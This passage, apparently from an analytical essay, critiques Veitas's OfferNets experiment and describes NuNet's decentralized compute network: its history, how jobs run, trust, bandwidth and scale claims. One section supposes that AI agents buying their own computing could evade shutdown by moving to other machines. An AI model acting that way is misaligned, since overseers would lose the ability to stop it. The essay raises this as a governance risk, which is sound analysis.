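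The simulated agents' demands were also fixed before the search began, unlike the changeable preferences Veitas had observed at the flea market. He criticized economic models for making the same assumption. He also represented each item by a single number, although he wanted to avoid reducing everything to a price. SingularityNET also describes a version that represents an item as a list of features it has or lacks, which is closer to the original idea. A single number is a reasonable simplification for testing a search method, but the results show little about whether people would be better off in such a market.

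The experiment involved some stigmergy, since one process created similarity links and another followed them. Veitas had designed a more interesting version, in which agents would use links left by earlier searches to find similar items more quickly. He thought this would let the network learn. SingularityNET planned to test this version in a second experiment, so the reported results do not show whether searches became more efficient with experience.

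The design called for each actor to store its own links, but the simulation kept the graph in a database, so even the network's structure was not fully decentralized. Veitas said he did this for convenience, because he knew of no software that could search a graph without a database. The comparison of search methods is still meaningful because the agents followed local search rules. But the experiment did not test how well the full design would work if machines storing parts of the graph failed or held conflicting versions of it.

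No intelligence emerged in the simulations either. The theory of open-ended intelligence would require the agents to develop new goals or combine into lasting individuals with goals of their own, and they did neither. They followed the experimenter's rules to find a cycle that the experimenter had planted. OfferNets is better evidence that Veitas could turn some of his concepts into working software than that the theory behind them is correct.

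### Why Veitas still preferred decentralization

Veitas had several reasons to continue despite the speed result, one of which was scale. SingularityNET wanted a system that could handle at least millions of points and tens of millions of links, and expected centralized search to become impractical long before that. The experiment was far smaller. The expectation rested partly on the claim that many graph algorithms take exponentially longer as a network grows. That may be true of finding the best possible set of trades for everyone, but the time needed to compare all pairs of items grows only with the square of their number. A central program could be faster still if it sorted the items by value and compared only those close together.

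A better argument for decentralization is that keeping a perfect central copy takes a lot of resources, but the copy doesn't have to be perfect. People find search engines useful even though their records of the web are incomplete and slightly outdated. Veitas argued that decentralized search can succeed by giving "good enough" answers quickly, so a fair comparison would allow a central program to do the same.

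Veitas also worried about networks that depend on a few very large hubs. He acknowledged that hubs such as search engines shorten the paths between other points and help a network survive random failures. But they also make it more vulnerable to deliberate attacks, and they can entrench inequality and reduce diversity. He wanted hubs to form when they were useful and dissolve afterwards. His concern about hubs seems to me the strongest reason to accept a slower search, because people may have good grounds for not wanting one company to control a market they rely on. It is less clear that decentralization would prevent such control, since, as Veitas noted, the dominant search engines grew from ordinary points in an open network.

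He also argued that centralized computing is a special case of decentralized computing. In a deterministic program, each step leads to exactly one next step, so a programmer can make a nondeterministic program deterministic by removing all but one of the possible next steps at each point. SingularityNET concluded that it makes sense to begin with a decentralized framework and let centralized processes emerge within it. But this argument treats unpredictability and decentralization as nearly the same thing, and a system can have either without the other. A lottery machine in a single office, for example, is unpredictable but not decentralized. A more general framework is also not necessarily a better place to start, since the drawbacks of its flexibility may outweigh the benefits.

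Veitas's main reply was that the experiment had measured the wrong thing. It compared how efficiently the two methods reached a known goal, whereas Veitas thought the purpose of decentralized computing was to deal with uncertainty. He argued that a specialized program will always be more efficient when its designers know the goal, but that self-organization becomes necessary when they do not yet understand the problem. Similarly, nothing could have specified today's species in advance, so the extinction of most earlier species, which makes evolution look wasteful, was part of finding them.

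He also applied this to AGI. Engineers usually begin with tight constraints and relax them if a system is not intelligent enough. Veitas wanted them to provide a few initial conditions, much as DNA does for an organism, and let the system develop through interaction with others. He acknowledged that choosing those conditions was the main engineering challenge, and he left the choice to each system's designers.

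A fixed goal plausibly favours a program built to reach it. But if the experiment was unsuited to showing the advantages of decentralization, it cannot count as evidence for them. Veitas doubted that the usual method of testing a hypothesis allowed a fair test of performance under uncertainty. Yet SingularityNET had already outlined a promising test, in which agents would constantly add and withdraw offers while researchers counted the matches found per unit of time. The project started with a fixed network because it was easier to build. If Veitas was right, decentralized search should perform better relative to a central program as offers change faster, because the central program would spend more of its time updating its records.

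## NuNet: building a network for shared computing

With NuNet, Veitas moved from simulated trades to real machines. The company makes software for *compute orchestration*, which means finding suitable machines for a computing job, then running and managing the job on them. The machines can belong to many owners, who earn the crypto token NTX when others use their machines. NuNet's home page, *Compute Orchestration for a Decentralized World*, listed Veitas as both chief executive and chief technology officer in May 2026.

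### From incubation to a live network

Veitas founded NuNet with Weinbaum and Goertzel inside SingularityNET. NuNet dates its start to 2018, when the project entered SingularityNET's X-Lab accelerator programme. Veitas gave the year as 2019, both to The Cryptonomist and in a sponsored interview with BeInCrypto. NuNet became a company in August 2021.

That October, NuNet (2021) published a white paper describing a "world computer" made up of phones, home computers, sensors, servers and data centres. Anyone with a phone would be able to earn tokens by installing an app. NuNet allowed up to three years for the network to become fully operational.

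NuNet sold its token, NTX, to the public in November 2021. Veitas told BeInCrypto that the sale followed a private round and a round for SingularityNET's community, and that trading would open on the crypto exchange Uniswap on 26 November. The white paper had proposed creating new tokens whenever the network completed a piece of work, so that the supply would grow with use, but NuNet instead fixed the supply at one billion. People could trade NTX for more than four years before they could spend it on a live network.

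NuNet took longer to build than Veitas expected. In February 2022 he told The Cryptonomist that a private test version existed and that a public one would follow after several more months of development. The public version's main feature would serve the operators who run the Cardano blockchain. He said nearly 57% of them relied on large technology companies' cloud services, so those companies could disrupt the blockchain by removing them. NuNet won a grant for this work, according to its *Decentralized SPO Computing*, and had finished its support for Cardano operators by October 2025. But in the same month, its *Project management portal* still listed the public test version as "not yet planned in detail". The live network opened on 2 March 2026, about four years after the interview.

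### How a job runs

Suppose a museum wants to transcribe 500 hours of recorded interviews. It needs one machine with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models, and a second machine to store the transcripts.

Owners of suitable machines first install NuNet's software and create digital keys for themselves and their machines. According to NuNet's *Device Management Service (DMS)*, a machine also needs a permission token from NuNet before it can interact with other machines on the public network. A machine without a GPU needs only 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of free disk space. Macs can send out jobs but can't run other people's.

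The museum also needs a contract with each owner. In the procedure NuNet documented in November 2025, the two sides negotiate outside the system and sign the contract, and NuNet Solutions (the company's commercial arm) or another trusted firm stores it. An owner's machine rejects any job without a valid contract.

The museum then describes the job in a file. It lists the programs to run, the processors and memory they need, and any limits on where the machines may be. It can also set a minimum speed and a maximum delay for the connection between the two machines. NuNet's *Ensemble Orchestration* gives the steps that follow:

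1. A program called an orchestrator broadcasts the museum's requirements.
2. Machines that meet the requirements send bids. If nobody bids for one of the two roles, the orchestrator broadcasts again until it has a full set or runs out of time.
3. The orchestrator tries combinations of bidders and discards any that break the museum's limits, such as two machines with a slow connection between them.
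4. It asks the chosen machines to commit. If either one fails to do so, it cancels the whole arrangement.
5. The machines join a private network and start the programs.

While the job runs, the orchestrator monitors it and can restart a program that fails. The museum can also name a standby machine to take over if another breaks down.

The commitment step deals with part of a problem that OfferNets left open, because no machine stays tied up when another drops out, but it doesn't settle who should deliver first. In a closed test, NuNet had the user approve the NTX payment by hand in a digital wallet after the job finished, so an owner could do the work and never get paid. The white paper's solution was to lock the payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, and release it once the user had received valid results. In November 2025, NuNet still listed this kind of contract as work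 to be done.

The need for a contract also makes matching jobs to machines less automatic than the home page suggests. In the documented procedure, people choose whom to deal with before the software starts looking, and a trusted firm holds their agreement, although the home page promises "no middlemen". This is a sensible way to start a network, but it is closer to ordinary contracting than to a market where strangers trade.

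### What NuNet took from the thesis

Veitas maintains NuNet's "yellow paper", a technical description of the whole system. The paper credits several parts of the design to his research on synthetic cognitive development and to the work on offer networks. NuNet's *Technology* names older sources for other parts.

| Part of NuNet | Source that NuNet credits | Use in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Independent processes that interact through messages | The actor model, as in the thesis | Machines and the programs running on them are actors |
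| Search along links between neighbours | The thesis | Intended for finding suitable machines |
| A market in computing | Research on offer networks | Owners and users trade computing for tokens |
| Records of events across the network | The OfferNets monitoring software | Developers use them to find faults and follow activity |
| Permission tokens | Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn's work of 1966 | They control who can ask a machine to do what |
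| Contracts for using machines | Mark Miller's work on electronic rights | They record what each side has agreed to |

Message passing is the clearest inheritance, since NuNet's machines interact much as the actors in the thesis do.

The search method is a more doubtful case. NuNet describes its matching as a search that moves through the network link by link, but the yellow paper calls the software for this "a placeholder". The documented procedure instead uses a broadcast, and the orchestrator compares all the bids in one place, so each job has a temporary centre. This resembles the centralized search that was usually faster in OfferNets, although no single orchestrator has to serve the whole network.

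Broadcasting is reasonable for a small network but would become a burden in the one Veitas has in mind. If a billion machines each broadcast one job a day, every machine would receive more than 11,000 requests a second. Local search could then be worth its drawbacks.

NuNet differs most from the earlier work in its use of money. Its token, NTX, is the kind of common currency that offer networks were meant to avoid. A common currency is practical because few owners of spare GPUs would want what a museum, for example, could offer in exchange for computing. NuNet keeps some of Veitas's concern with what prices leave out, since users can also choose machines by location, speed and hardware.

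The white paper also predicted that the network would learn from its users and "progressively undergo cognitive development". The procedure above does not require this, since the museum sets the goal and the software searches for suitable machines.

### Veitas's case against concentrated AI

In the 2022 interview with The Cryptonomist, Veitas argued that large technology companies had been consolidating power since the 1990s, first in online commerce and social media and then in cloud computing. He expected more sophisticated AI to help them make themselves indispensable and shut out competitors. They could also afford machine learning on a scale others could not.

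His alternative was to extend the open-source movement from software to the machines that run it. Developers already share the code of Linux and the Apache web server. NuNet and SingularityNET would add a network "owned by all and not controlled by anybody" that would pay people according to what they contributed. NuNet made a similar case in the white paper, arguing that a single training run could cost millions of dollars, more than most researchers and small firms could afford.

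Veitas was right that control over computing hardware is a source of power. Researchers without their own GPUs have to rent them, usually from a company that may also be a competitor. A second source would help them even if it were much smaller.

The comparison with open source is weaker, because people can copy a program at almost no cost, but every hour of computing uses electricity and wears out hardware. Large data centres buy power and chips in bulk and keep the chips in constant use. If a network pays people strictly by contribution, the owners of the most machines will earn the most, and they may be the same companies that Veitas wanted to challenge.

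### Slow connections

Distance makes it hard to train large models on scattered machines. The GPUs in a data centre share the work by constantly exchanging updates over very fast links. A model with 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about 20 gigabytes in a common format. At 50 megabits per second, the lowest speed NuNet accepts for a machine with a GPU, sending an update that size takes 53 minutes. If the machines did this after each of 100,000 training steps, the transfers alone would take ten years.

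Researchers have found ways to exchange updates much less often. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which each group of machines trains separately for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes. With eight groups, it performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. That would cut the ten years of transfers to about a week. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents.

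This makes Veitas's hope more realistic than it was in 2022, but mainly for people with powerful hardware. Each machine that trained INTELLECT-1 had eight data-centre GPUs. NuNet accepts GPUs with 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a 20-gigabyte model. Splitting the model between several of these GPUs would require the frequent exchanges that DiLoCo avoids.

NuNet mainly handles this problem by letting users set limits on the connections between their machines. The limits help users avoid unsuitable connections, but can't create a fast one where none exists. The white paper also proposed starting with genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the best and vary them. Even a weak machine with an unreliable connection can test one candidate by itself. The museum's job is also easy to divide, because each recording can go to a different machine.

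NuNet's *The Decentralized Compute Network* lists AI training among the jobs users can run. In October 2025, however, NuNet had not yet scheduled its project to connect the network with machine-learning platforms.

### Untrusted machines

The museum also has to trust the people who own the machines. An owner might read the interviews, or skip half of them and return invented text.

NuNet checks the identity and permissions behind every message. These checks can show which machine sent a transcript, but not whether the transcript is accurate. The white paper offered no general guarantee of correct results. Its design relied mainly on reputation and payment to encourage honesty, and used technical proofs for the few kinds of job that allow them. Reputation works best when users can recognize bad work. The museum could check a sample against the recordings, or pay two owners to do the same job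 and compare the results, which would double the price.

Privacy is harder to protect. NuNet's *DMS Ensemble Format* warns users that the machine's owner can see any password they put in a job file, and advises them to include one only if they trust the owner. The white paper suggested secure hardware, which can shield data from the owner while a program runs, but many home computers don't have it.

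Owners also take a risk by running other people's code. NuNet separates that code from the rest of the machine with standard tools such as Docker. But its own software needs broad permissions on Linux, so until developers can narrow them, NuNet tells owners to make sure the machine "can handle security risks."

### Who could stop a harmful job

If nobody controls a network, no one can stop people from using it to break into computers or train a dangerous model. To address this risk, NuNet said in its white paper that it would propose ethical rules, which the community would later shape and enforce. It also promised that anybody could use the network in a "generally unrestricted way". These aims conflict when the community is slow to act, or when some owners profit from a harmful job.

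For now, NuNet has more control than Veitas's slogan implies. It approves newcomers to the live network, and in a workflow dated February 2025, both sides had to check that NuNet Solutions had approved the other before work began. The company could presumably refuse a known criminal. But approving an organization does not reveal what its programs will do. And because the code is open source, anyone could use it to set up a separate network without these checks.

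The question matters more if the users are AI systems. NuNet advertises AI agents that find their own computing power, move between providers and pay without human involvement. Such an agent would be harder to switch off, because it could continue on another machine after one owner shut it down. A company that issues permissions could try to withdraw the agent's access everywhere. If NuNet gave up that role, as full decentralization would seem to require, many separate owners would have to act together to stop it.

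### Ambition and scale

NuNet expects the world to have more than 30 billion connected sensors and appliances and 19 billion mobile devices by 2029. It estimates that this hardware could supply 3×10²¹ operations per second when idle, enough each year to train 10,000 models comparable to today's most advanced language models.

Over a year, that rate gives about 9.5×10²⁸ operations, or 9.5×10²⁴ for each model, which is too few to train a leading model. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, applies the term "frontier model" only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That is more than 50 times NuNet's figure for each model. The same idle computing would train fewer than 200 models of Grok 4's size a year.

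Even 200 would be a lot, but the estimate also assumes that the devices can work together efficiently. Each one would have to average about 60 billion operations per second, which is easy for a modern phone but far beyond a simple temperature sensor. About three million Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs could match the combined rate at the precision common in AI training, and with fast connections they would be much easier to use than 49 billion scattered devices.

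The actual network is tiny by comparison. On 5 May 2026, two months after the launch, NuNet showed 29 connected devices, about two for each of its 15 team members, so it had not yet attracted many owners. The network's total capacity can't be determined from this count, because one device could be a laptop or a powerful server.

NuNet names three outside deployments, and the descriptions are its own:

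- HOMEPUTE369 uses AI agents to manage energy in smart buildings. The target is to cut electricity costs by about 30%.
- Auki Labs uses the network for Posemesh, a system that helps robots and augmented-reality devices work out where they are.
- Serverista uses it to set up and manage virtual machines in data centres.

NuNet describes all three as real workloads on the live network but doesn't report how much computing they use or what they pay. The Posemesh project was still waiting for detailed planning in October 2025, so its deployment was at most a few months old when NuNet listed it.

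These projects suggest a more modest use for the software than training leading AI models. A building's energy system can process data on site, which keeps the data private and makes a lost internet connection matter less. The machines may also belong to one owner or to a few who know each other, so trust is much less of a problem. Such customers need good orchestration software but have less need for a global market or a token.
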